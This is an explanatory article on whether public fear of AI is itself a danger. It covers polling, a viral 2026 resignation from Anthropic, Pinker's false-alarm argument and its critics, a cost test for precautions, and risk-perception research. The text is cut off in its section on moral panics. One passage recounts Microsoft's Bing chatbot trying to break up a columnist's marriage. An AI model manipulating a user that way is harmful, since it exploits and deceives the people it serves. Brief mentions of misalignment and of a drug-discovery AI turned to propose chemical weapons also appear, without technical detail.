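# Public Fear of AI as a Risk in Its Own Right

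## What people fear about AI, and how many fear it

Public fear of AI is worry among non-specialists that artificial intelligence will do grave harm, from taking their jobs to ending the human species. People can dislike AI without fearing it, for example because they find chatbots tiresome or think AI companies owe novelists money for training on their books. The fear is now common, at least in the United States. Some philosophers, economists and commentators argue that it is a danger in its own right, because what people and governments do in response can cause serious harm whether or not AI itself does.

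### The basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Most of the current argument is about systems like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text and other data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Companies increasingly let these systems work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

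The worst fears about superintelligence usually involve misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned chatbot can do some damage, but its owners can switch it off. They might not be able to switch off a misaligned superintelligence, so some people consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A person's P(doom), a half-joking term borrowed from probability notation, is their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. A pause is a deliberate halt or delay, temporary or indefinite, in developing more powerful AI.

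### What the worry is about

Most Americans expect AI to take jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a higher share, 79%, over a shorter period of ten years, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Pew let people answer "not sure", as 14% did, which probably explains part of the gap. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who can already picture driverless trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

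Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios adds that research points to a smaller share of actual job losses, but the two numbers are not really comparable because dozens of people may know the same laid-off worker.

People also fear what other people will do with AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Privacy is a related concern. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 76% of Americans were concerned about its effect on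 government surveillance.

In the same YouGov survey, 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's development. Worry about human relationships is strongest among adults under 30, who grew up online. Pew finds that they are the most likely age group to think AI will be bad for society, and that they largely expect it to make connection and creativity harder to find, even though most of them use chatbots.

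AI runs in data centers, which are large facilities full of computer servers. YouGov (2026) found that 60% of Americans would oppose one in their own community, while 24% would support it. People can oppose a data center without having any opinion about superintelligence.

The remaining fear is that AI will cause human extinction, or that humans will lose control of it in a way that ends about as badly. This fear is the hardest to measure, and in September 2026 it became the one in the headlines.

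### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model does most of its learning from raw data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote of the two companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported that the post had 104 million views by the next day.

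The resignation letter drew an unusual public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage.

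A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, published on 16 September, found that 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026; Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). This view was held by 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's. Only 26% of respondents thought AI leaders were talking up the danger as a marketing stunt. That is a little surprising, because Quinnipiac found two weeks later that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in those leaders. Perhaps people find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the interests of the person giving it.

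### How many expect the worst

"Terrified" and "fear" are the headline writers' words. Politico's respondents said how likely they thought something was, and a person can put a moderate chance on a catastrophe without being afraid of it. The wording of the question also matters a good deal. Quinnipiac, YouGov and the magazine The Argument also asked about AI and human survival in 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents The Argument's poll. The answers range from 22% to 73%.

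| Poll | Date and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Politico | September 2026; over 2,000 US adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain"; 22% very small or none |
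| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 29 May to 1 June 2026; US adults | The claim that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% agree, 50% disagree |

The two high numbers come from questions that use the word "could". Agreeing that AI could destroy humanity only means not ruling it out, and "could potentially" is an even weaker claim. Questions about concern are also ambiguous. One respondent may say "very concerned" because they think extinction is probable, and another because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely.

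The low numbers are also easy to misread. YouGov took its statement from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the best-known pessimists, and the statement says flatly that everyone will die. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone should disagree with it, so YouGov's conclusion that most Americans do not see AI as an existential threat goes further than its question allows. Together, the four polls are consistent with a public in which roughly a fifth to a quarter expect AI to end humanity and a majority will not dismiss the possibility. Quoting the 63% as the share who expect doom confuses these two groups.

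Support for remedies also seems to depend on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough that development should pause outright. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found just under two thirds in favor of an immediate pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, only 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% chose going slower. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Much of the apparent support for a pause seems to come from people who would prefer to slow development but weren't given that option.

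Poll results vary widely even on simple approval of AI. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which voters liked AI less than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported that four months later the polling firm HarrisX found 56% of voters favorable to AI and 36% unfavorable. No event in between obviously explains a swing that large, and differences in the questions and samples seem a likelier cause than a change in opinion.

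### Has the fear grown?

Our World in Data notes that long-run comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, so the few polls that repeat a question word for word are more useful than many single surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, the year ChatGPT became widely known. It has hardly changed since, at 51%, 50%, and then 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

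Although the overall share of adults who are concerned has stayed flat, the share among those under 30 rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. In Gallup's polls, the share who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The recent rise was sharpest among people aged 18 to 29.

Fear that AI will cause human extinction showed no upward trend among American adults between April 2023 and June 2025, a period of very rapid progress in AI. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November. YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

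YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. An undated Clearer Thinking study, which compared sixteen worries about AI, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern and that demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation between people. If YouGov is right, those findings may be going out of date.

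The comparison with 2023 cannot show how much of the change came from Coxon and the company leaders in September and how much from the three years before. Attention surged that month, but much of the worry was already there. On questions that pollsters asked both before and after September, there is little sign of a jump. Quinnipiac found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The share who think AI is moving too fast was 71% in a YouGov poll in early May and 65% at the end of that month. Ortutay and Sanders report 64% in October, though from a different pollster, the Associated Press-NORC Center.

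There is less evidence from outside the United States. Pew has asked its question in 24 other countries, and Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of them, so American figures are a poor guide to opinion worldwide. British opinion has moved in the same direction as American opinion. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden ten-point rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry rose further after the September 2026 warnings.

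### How much it matters to people

About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few people pick AI when they have to choose between issues. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it off that list. That 25% is more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely. They may not believe it in the way they believe everyday facts, or they may think voting can't do anything about it. The Argument finished its interviews three months before Coxon resigned, so the 6% may now be too low.

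YouGov found in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common choice, at 55%, and 34% chose climate change.

Fear of AI is widespread, but until very recently most people ranked it low among their worries. That matters to the claim that the fear is dangerous, because a worry does little damage if people mention it to pollsters and then forget it. It might do a great deal of damage if it influences legislatures and investors, or leads governments to refuse to cooperate, though it might also prevent a disaster. The question is whether people, firms and governments cause serious harm because of public fear of AI, and whether that harm outweighs whatever the fear prevents. Some critics of the idea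 reply that the fear is warranted, others that it has changed little, and others that calling it a danger mainly serves those who want no limits on AI. The strongest version of the claim is that fear could itself cause a catastrophe, for instance by stopping humanity from ever building advanced AI, which would permanently forfeit whatever such AI would have made possible.

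## What it means to call fear a risk in its own right

People who call fear of AI dangerous may mean that it does some harm, that it does more harm than it prevents, or that the harm it does could be catastrophic. These claims are very different but easy to confuse. A writer can give good evidence that fear does some harm and then draw a conclusion that holds only if the harm is catastrophic.

### What each claim would take to show

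Fear nearly always has some downside. People who fear burglars, for example, spend money on locks. Two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus accepted that AI carries many real risks, but wrote that constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies had made the situation worse. Supporting a claim like that requires identifying something people did because of the fear and showing that they wouldn't have done it otherwise.

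Showing that fear of AI caused a harm is harder than it sounds. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at a related claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. It splits the claim into alleged effects, such as drawing investment into AI, and asks whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) had grown nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the paper found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, since such a popular product could attract both money and worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of the paper's authors works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute,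 so the paper isn't a neutral source. Its questions are still fair, and anyone who blames fear of AI for a law or a cancelled project should have to answer them too.

Fear of AI may well do harm whether or not AI itself is dangerous, but judging whether it does more harm than good requires a view on how dangerous AI is. The benefit of fear is the harm it prevents, and estimating that means judging how likely the danger was and how much acting on the fear reduced it. Pointing to the harm fear does therefore doesn't avoid the argument about how dangerous AI is, though people sometimes present it as if it did.

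No fear of a technology has ever ended civilization, so the evidence that a fear could cause a catastrophe has to be partly hypothetical. It would be a plausible series of steps from public fear to disaster, with some reason to think each step likely. People who argue that AI could cause extinction offer the same kind of evidence, and anyone who dismisses their scenarios as speculation should be equally skeptical of scenarios in which fear causes the disaster. A fear that could cause a catastrophe might still do more good than harm. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one but removed a one-in-a-hundred chance of an equally bad one, people would be better off with the fear.

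### Pinker's argument

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made the best-known general case for treating fear as a risk in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a chapter on existential threats that covers asteroids, engineered viruses, nuclear war and AI. In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, he argues that false alarms about catastrophe "can themselves be catastrophic" and can do more harm than prompting unnecessary precautions. His examples are the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, which he traces to fear of a mythical "missile gap", and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also argues that people have limited money, thought and anxiety, so whatever they devote to exotic threats leaves less for climate change and nuclear war. Finally, he worries that people who expect doom will become fatalistic and stop trying to prevent it.

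The argument about false alarms has three premises:

1. Fear of a danger causes people or governments to respond.
2. The response exceeds what the danger warrants.
3. The excess does grave harm.

Fear is a risk in its own right only if it changes what people do, the response is out of proportion to the danger, and the excess is large. A fear that changes nothing harms no one, except perhaps the person who has it. If the response is proportionate, the losses it causes are justified by the safety it provides. If the excess is small, the result is waste, which falls far short of catastrophe.

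The most persistent critic of the chapter is Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk. Torres wrote a long critique that goes through one part of the chapter almost sentence by sentence, and a shorter version for the magazine Salon. Pinker answered in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne published online. Much of the exchange is about whether Pinker quoted people fairly, which has little to do with whether his argument is sound. But Torres and others also raise objections that bear on each premise.

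#### Does fear cause the response?

Pinker's historical examples involve frightened governments more clearly than frightened publics. George W. Bush warned Americans of a mushroom cloud while making the case for war in Iraq. That looks at least as much like a leader using fear to win support for a decision as like public fear forcing one.

In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Torres also disputes how fear affects people. Pinker cites the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who thinks "collapse anxiety", the fear that civilization may fall apart, is a major reason Americans aren't happier. Torres looked for data supporting this claim and found none, and argues that worry might just as well lead people to vote for politicians who think further ahead, or to take up useful research. David Denkenberger, for example, studies how to feed everyone after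 a global catastrophe, and Torres credits that work to this sort of anxiety. Denkenberger's example is also thin evidence, because people who make a career of preventing disasters are not typical of people who worry about them.

In Pinker's account, fear leads governments to start wars and citizens to give up. Both can happen, but to apply this to AI, we need a way to predict whether fear will produce too much action or too little, and neither side offers one.

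#### Does the response exceed the danger?

Pinker gives a general reason to think so and one specific to AI. The general reason is that nobody can measure the probability of a very rare event in a complex system. An expert who puts it at one in a thousand is mostly reporting a feeling of confidence, and vivid stories inflate that feeling. The second reason is that he finds the AI scenarios silly. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI wouldn't be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.

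Torres answers that many specialists don't consider the risk small. An informal survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford produced a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. People who choose to study extinction probably expect it more than other experts do, so 19% may well be too high. Biases can also push estimates down. No species can look back on its own extinction, so any species that studies its past will find that it has always survived, even if it was very lucky.

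The bigger problem for Pinker is that he describes the exotic threats as having "minuscule or unknown probabilities", which are very different things. A large response is excessive if the probability is minuscule, but if it is unknown, nobody knows whether the response is excessive, and the premise is unsupported.

In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who admired the book, points out a conflict in Pinker's case about AI. Pinker treats intelligence as a bundle of tools separate from motivation, but he also says that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant by their instructions and so wouldn't do anything monstrous. If motivation really is separate, a system could understand people perfectly well and still use its abilities for something that looks insane to them.

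In Coyne's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker replies to Torres that the threat of AI catastrophe is completely hypothetical and that most AI researchers dismiss it. He says no one would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, for the same reason that his food processor has a safety guard. *Enlightenment Now* also lists Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, as a skeptic about AI catastrophe. Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, reported that Russell is one of the most prominent people warning of it, and that Russell had confirmed the mistake by email. Pinker answered that Russell's article also gives reasons for optimism and lists ways to manage the risk. But Russell can believe that people will manage the risk if they work on it and still think they would be foolish not to.

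Some of Pinker's case has aged badly. In Quillette's *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), he called AI that displaces humans "a sci-fi fantasy" and reported that many experts thought deep learning, the method behind today's systems, had stalled. Deep learning has since produced ChatGPT and later systems. This progress weakens his grounds for calling the worry excessive, though it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

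#### Does the excess do grave harm?

Pinker compares fear of AI to fear of the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and in the 1990s experts warned that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion fixing the problem. Almost nothing went wrong, and Pinker notes that many countries and small businesses that had done nothing were fine too. Torres replies that the newspaper article and documentary Pinker relied on were more balanced than his account of them. According to the documentary, the US Senate found that the work had averted a crisis, though possibly with 30% overspending.

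If Pinker is right about Y2K, the world wasted $100 billion, but that wasn't a catastrophe. The example supports the claim that fear has costs, and perhaps that the costs can exceed the benefits. He has to rely on the arms race and Iraq to show that fear can cause catastrophic harm.

His essay also lists the ozone hole among the global problems that the world has dealt with. Governments dealt with it because scientists raised an alarm, so anyone who counts Iraq as a harm caused by fear should also count protecting the ozone layer as a benefit.

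Pinker says that Y2K doesn't make every warning false, and he wants people to rank threats and work on the serious ones. This is sensible, but ranking threats requires some idea of how likely they are, and he thinks such estimates are little more than guesses for rare catastrophes.

Aaronson agrees with Pinker that it is useful to stay conditionally optimistic about climate change, but he observes that a useful belief may still be untrue, like a patient's faith in a placebo. Similarly, if gloom about AI does damage, that is a reason to be careful how people talk about the danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

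### The cost test

Pinker has no rule for weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from ignoring a real danger. The usual rule is to compare expected costs. Let *p* be the probability of the danger, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of that loss that a precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, people pay *C* for certain and still face an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. The precaution pays when

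*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the disaster would cost 1,000 and that a precaution costing 10 would prevent half of that loss. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 5, so people end up 5 worse off by taking it. At 5%, it prevents an expected loss of 25, so they end up 15 better off. The precaution breaks even at 2%.

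Fear doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects whether people take the precaution. If the public is frightened enough to insist on it, the fear leaves them 5 worse off when the chance is really 1%, and 15 better off when it is 5%. The people are equally frightened and do the same thing in both cases; only the chance differs. Disagreements about AI are far wider than the gap between 1% and 5%. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, says that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. That essay continues a dispute in which Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called most such scenarios preposterous, and Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's writing on the subject dishonorable.

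The test also helps separate three kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a burdensome precaution against a danger that was absent or much smaller than believed. A miss is a failure to act against a real danger. People usually discover both of these mistakes afterwards. An overreaction is a response that can be expected to do more harm than it prevents, and people can judge that only by what was known when they chose it.

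A false alarm isn't necessarily an overreaction. Suppose a country faces twenty unrelated dangers like the one above, each with a 5% chance of being real, and takes the precaution against all of them. It spends 200. On average, one of the dangers turns out to be real, and the precaution against it saves 500. The policy was a good one even though the other nineteen precautions turned out to be unnecessary. So a long list of past panics that came to nothing can't show by itself that people overreacted, though such lists are often used to argue that fear of AI is overblown. To judge whether people overreacted, we would also need to know how many real dangers they missed and what each precaution cost.

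### When the precaution is dangerous too

So far the precaution has only cost money. But precautions can also cause disasters. Pinker mentions a NASA idea to keep a supervolcano from erupting by pumping in water to cool its magma. Torres points out that this was only a thought experiment, and that pumping in the water might set off the eruption.

Let *q* be the chance that the precaution causes a disaster, and *D* the loss from that disaster. The precaution now pays only when

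*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *D*.

(Two disasters can't both destroy the same thing, so this counts a little of the loss twice, but that hardly matters when the probabilities are small.) The table continues the example for the case where the second disaster would be as bad as the first.

| Chance of the danger | Expected harm prevented | Net result if the precaution is safe | Net result if it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster |
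|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 2% | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 5% | 25 | +15 | +5 |

At a 5% danger, the precaution stops paying once its own chance of causing disaster passes 1.5%.

For existential risks, the ordinary cost *C* barely matters, because any amount of money is small next to the loss of humanity's future. If the two disasters are about equally bad, the decision depends mainly on whether *p* × *e*, the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of one disaster, is larger than *q*, the amount by which it raises the chance of the other. The strongest claim about fear of AI concerns *q*. Its supporters have to argue that some fear response, such as a permanent ban, has a real chance of causing a loss comparable to extinction, and that this chance is larger than the reduction in danger the response would bring.

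Under the precautionary principle, possible serious harm justifies restriction even before the harm is proved. This doesn't help here, because if a technology and a ban on it could both do serious harm, the principle justifies restricting both.

The test works poorly when the losses are enormous. A large enough *L* would justify almost any precaution against almost any danger, however far-fetched, and a large enough *D* would rule out the same precaution. People who distrust this arithmetic when others use it to justify drastic limits on AI have just as much reason to distrust it when someone uses it to argue that the limits would be catastrophic.

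### Hard cases

A well-founded fear can produce a bad law. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers easily got an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, so fear of AI-assisted poisoners is reasonable. But if a legislature responded by banning AI from all drug research, the ban would stop honest laboratories and not criminals. In the terms of the test, *p* might be as high as 20%, but *e* might be only 2%, and with the other numbers unchanged the law would prevent an expected 4 at a cost of 10. The law would be an overreaction that left a real danger almost as large as before. Calming the public wouldn't fix this, but a better law might.

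The response to a mistaken fear can also do some good. According to the documentary on Y2K, the repair work helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though nobody paid for it with that in mind. A full accounting should add such side benefits to the harm prevented. But they are a poor argument for encouraging mistaken fears, because someone who wants the side benefit can usually get it more efficiently by pursuing it directly.

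Some opposition to AI has little to do with fear, such as a novelist's demand that AI companies pay for her books, or a family's dislike of a noisy data center next door. If such opposition stops a project, counting that as a harm caused by fear would make fear look more damaging than it is. One way to check is to ask whether the opposition would fade if people became convinced that AI was safe, which the novelist's demand would not.

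Fear of losing a job is harder to classify. A truck driver who opposes driverless trucks because he expects to lose his living is afraid, but he is also defending his own interest, and he may be right. A law that protected him would save him a great deal and cost shippers and their customers something. The test adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it can't show whether that trade is fair.

The last case is harm caused by officials' beliefs about the public. Disaster sociologists have found that mass panic is rare in floods, fires and earthquakes, and that most people stay fairly calm and help each other. Officials often expect panic anyway and do damage by trying to prevent it, a pattern these sociologists call elite panic. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor pulled police off search and rescue to deal with looters, and many of the reports of violence that had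 frightened officials turned out to be false.

Something similar could happen with AI if a government hid evidence that a system is dangerous because it thought the public couldn't cope, or rushed through emergency powers to prevent a panic that was never going to happen. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, far more Americans wanted AI development to go slower than wanted it to stop, so an official who expected a mob would be misreading them. Public fear wouldn't be to blame for such harm, which could happen even if the public were calm. People who warn governments about the dangers of public fear could themselves be raising a false alarm.

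## How fear of AI spreads, and the stories that carry it

Jacob Coxon's resignation post contained very little that was new. Ball points out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the same danger in 2014, Stephen Hawking warned of it for years, and politicians had already held summits on it. New evidence therefore can't explain much of the alarm in September 2026. Research on how people judge risks and pass those judgments on explains some of it. Most of that research is older than ChatGPT, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

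### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power on many scales, including how new each one was and how much control people had over it. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) found that most answers reflected either dread or unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard if it seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and threatens people who never agreed to it. A hazard is unfamiliar if it is new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by scientists.

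The more people dread something, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings, by contrast, mostly followed the number of deaths per year. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Superintelligence would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. It might kill everyone, few people have agreed to it, and it doesn't exist yet. Experts can't judge it by deaths caused, as they usually do, because it hasn't caused any. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants arouses much less dread, though it may already be doing harm.

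People with little direct experience of a technology depend on what others tell them about it. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that media coverage especially influences opinion about novel technologies like AI, which ordinary people have little experience of. Many people now use chatbots every day, but no one has experience of superintelligence.

Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the fear, though, because concern has risen sharply among young adults, most of whom use chatbots. They may be worried about things they know well, like their job prospects and friendships.

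### Probability neglect

When people feel strongly about an outcome, they tend to think about how bad it would be and not how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. In one of the experiments behind the idea, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance, so the odds made little difference. The odds mattered much more when the threat was losing $20, where the typical answers were $1 and $18.

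Ball describes a possible AI example. The day after Coxon's post, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable". The presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." That is a fair response to 10%, but if viewers would have been just as shocked by 0.1%, their fear would be no guide to the size of the danger, and they might demand the same precautions whether or not the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

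Probability neglect can make people too complacent as well as too afraid, because they tend to treat small risks as zero until something makes them vivid. Newton (2026) says in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the mainstream had largely dismissed existential risk from AI as fantasy before Coxon's post. If the true risk was a few percent, dismissing it was also a mistake.

### Availability cascades

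People judge an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. In 1999, Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how this habit can make a belief reinforce itself, a process they called an availability cascade. Someone raises an alarm. People who know little about the subject treat other people's concern as evidence, so every new believer makes the claim look better supported. Some people who doubt it keep quiet to avoid seeming callous or ignorant. The talk brings the danger to mind more easily, so it seems more likely and people talk about it more.

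Coxon's post, which Newton says drew 159 million views, spread in much this way. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that well-known scientists backed him, including Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to arrive gradually and safely but now warned, "Most people could die." The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative outlet, found it suspicious that a "random guy" had appeared on nearly every television station in one night. Television producers watch each other's programs, so this could have happened without anyone arranging it.

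Earlier resignations drew less attention, and Fortune (2026) suggests this was because the public wasn't ready. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, there was hardly any organized opposition to data centers, and much of the public saw the company's troubles as boardroom drama. By September 2026, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing. Fortune's explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few resignations. Coxon's blunt wording and the support he got from colleagues might explain the difference just as well.

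A cascade can also reveal what people already believed. Kuran is known for his work on people who hide their real opinions until enough others speak up. A year before Coxon resigned, Eliezer Yudkowsky said in an interview for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". Merchant (2026) reports in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that several researchers still at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly confirmed that they shared Coxon's fears. If they had formed those views at work, long before the post, their agreement is better evidence than a million shares by strangers, though it isn't fully independent, because people in the same few companies also influence each other.

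Polls taken before and after September differed little, so the cascade seems to have changed what people talked about more than what they believed.

### The social amplification of risk

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter rules and more public opposition to nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain how an event that does so little physical damage can have such large effects.

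They argue that news of a risk passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, activists and friends. At each one, people select some of the information, interpret it, attach their values to it, compare their reaction with their peers', and pass on a changed version. Repetition makes the news more credible, especially when it seems to come from different sources. Eventually people act on it, which can lead to further effects such as lost sales, new laws or suspicion of other technologies.

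*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) describes how alarm about AI spread in 2023 after a strange conversation with a chatbot. In February, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot tried to break up the marriage of the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Microsoft's technology chief said a company would normally just fix such a bug and apologize, but this one produced one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. Open letters about existential risk followed that spring, and in June the cover of Time magazine read "THE END OF HUMANITY". The paper calls Roose's story a turning point. That may give the story too much credit, since OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March, and that gave people a better reason to worry.

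Ordinary users amplify risks too. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found users telling readers to "see what others are saying" and expanding single complaints into long lists of social consequences. According to *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), news coverage before chatbots dealt mostly with productivity and efficiency, and more recent studies find that it is becoming more negative, particularly in North America.

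The same stations can make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon gas in homes as risks that worried the public less than they should have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks something similar happened with AI. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language that resembled religion or science fiction, and that this caused a backlash. By 2025 and 2026, enthusiasm about AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions. The earlier alarm may have made people less willing to listen to careful warnings.

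Kasperson and colleagues don't claim to predict which risks will grow this way. They also reject the idea that society distorts a "true" risk. Their framework is therefore useful for tracing how fear of AI spread, but not for deciding whether people are too afraid.

### Is it a moral panic?

A moral panic is a surge of disproportionate public alarm about a group or thing portrayed as a danger to society. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a book about British mods and rockers, two groups of teenagers whose seaside scuffles caused a national outcry. In his account, newspapers exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn the culprits, experts diagnose the problem, and officials introduce measures that often outlast the alarm.

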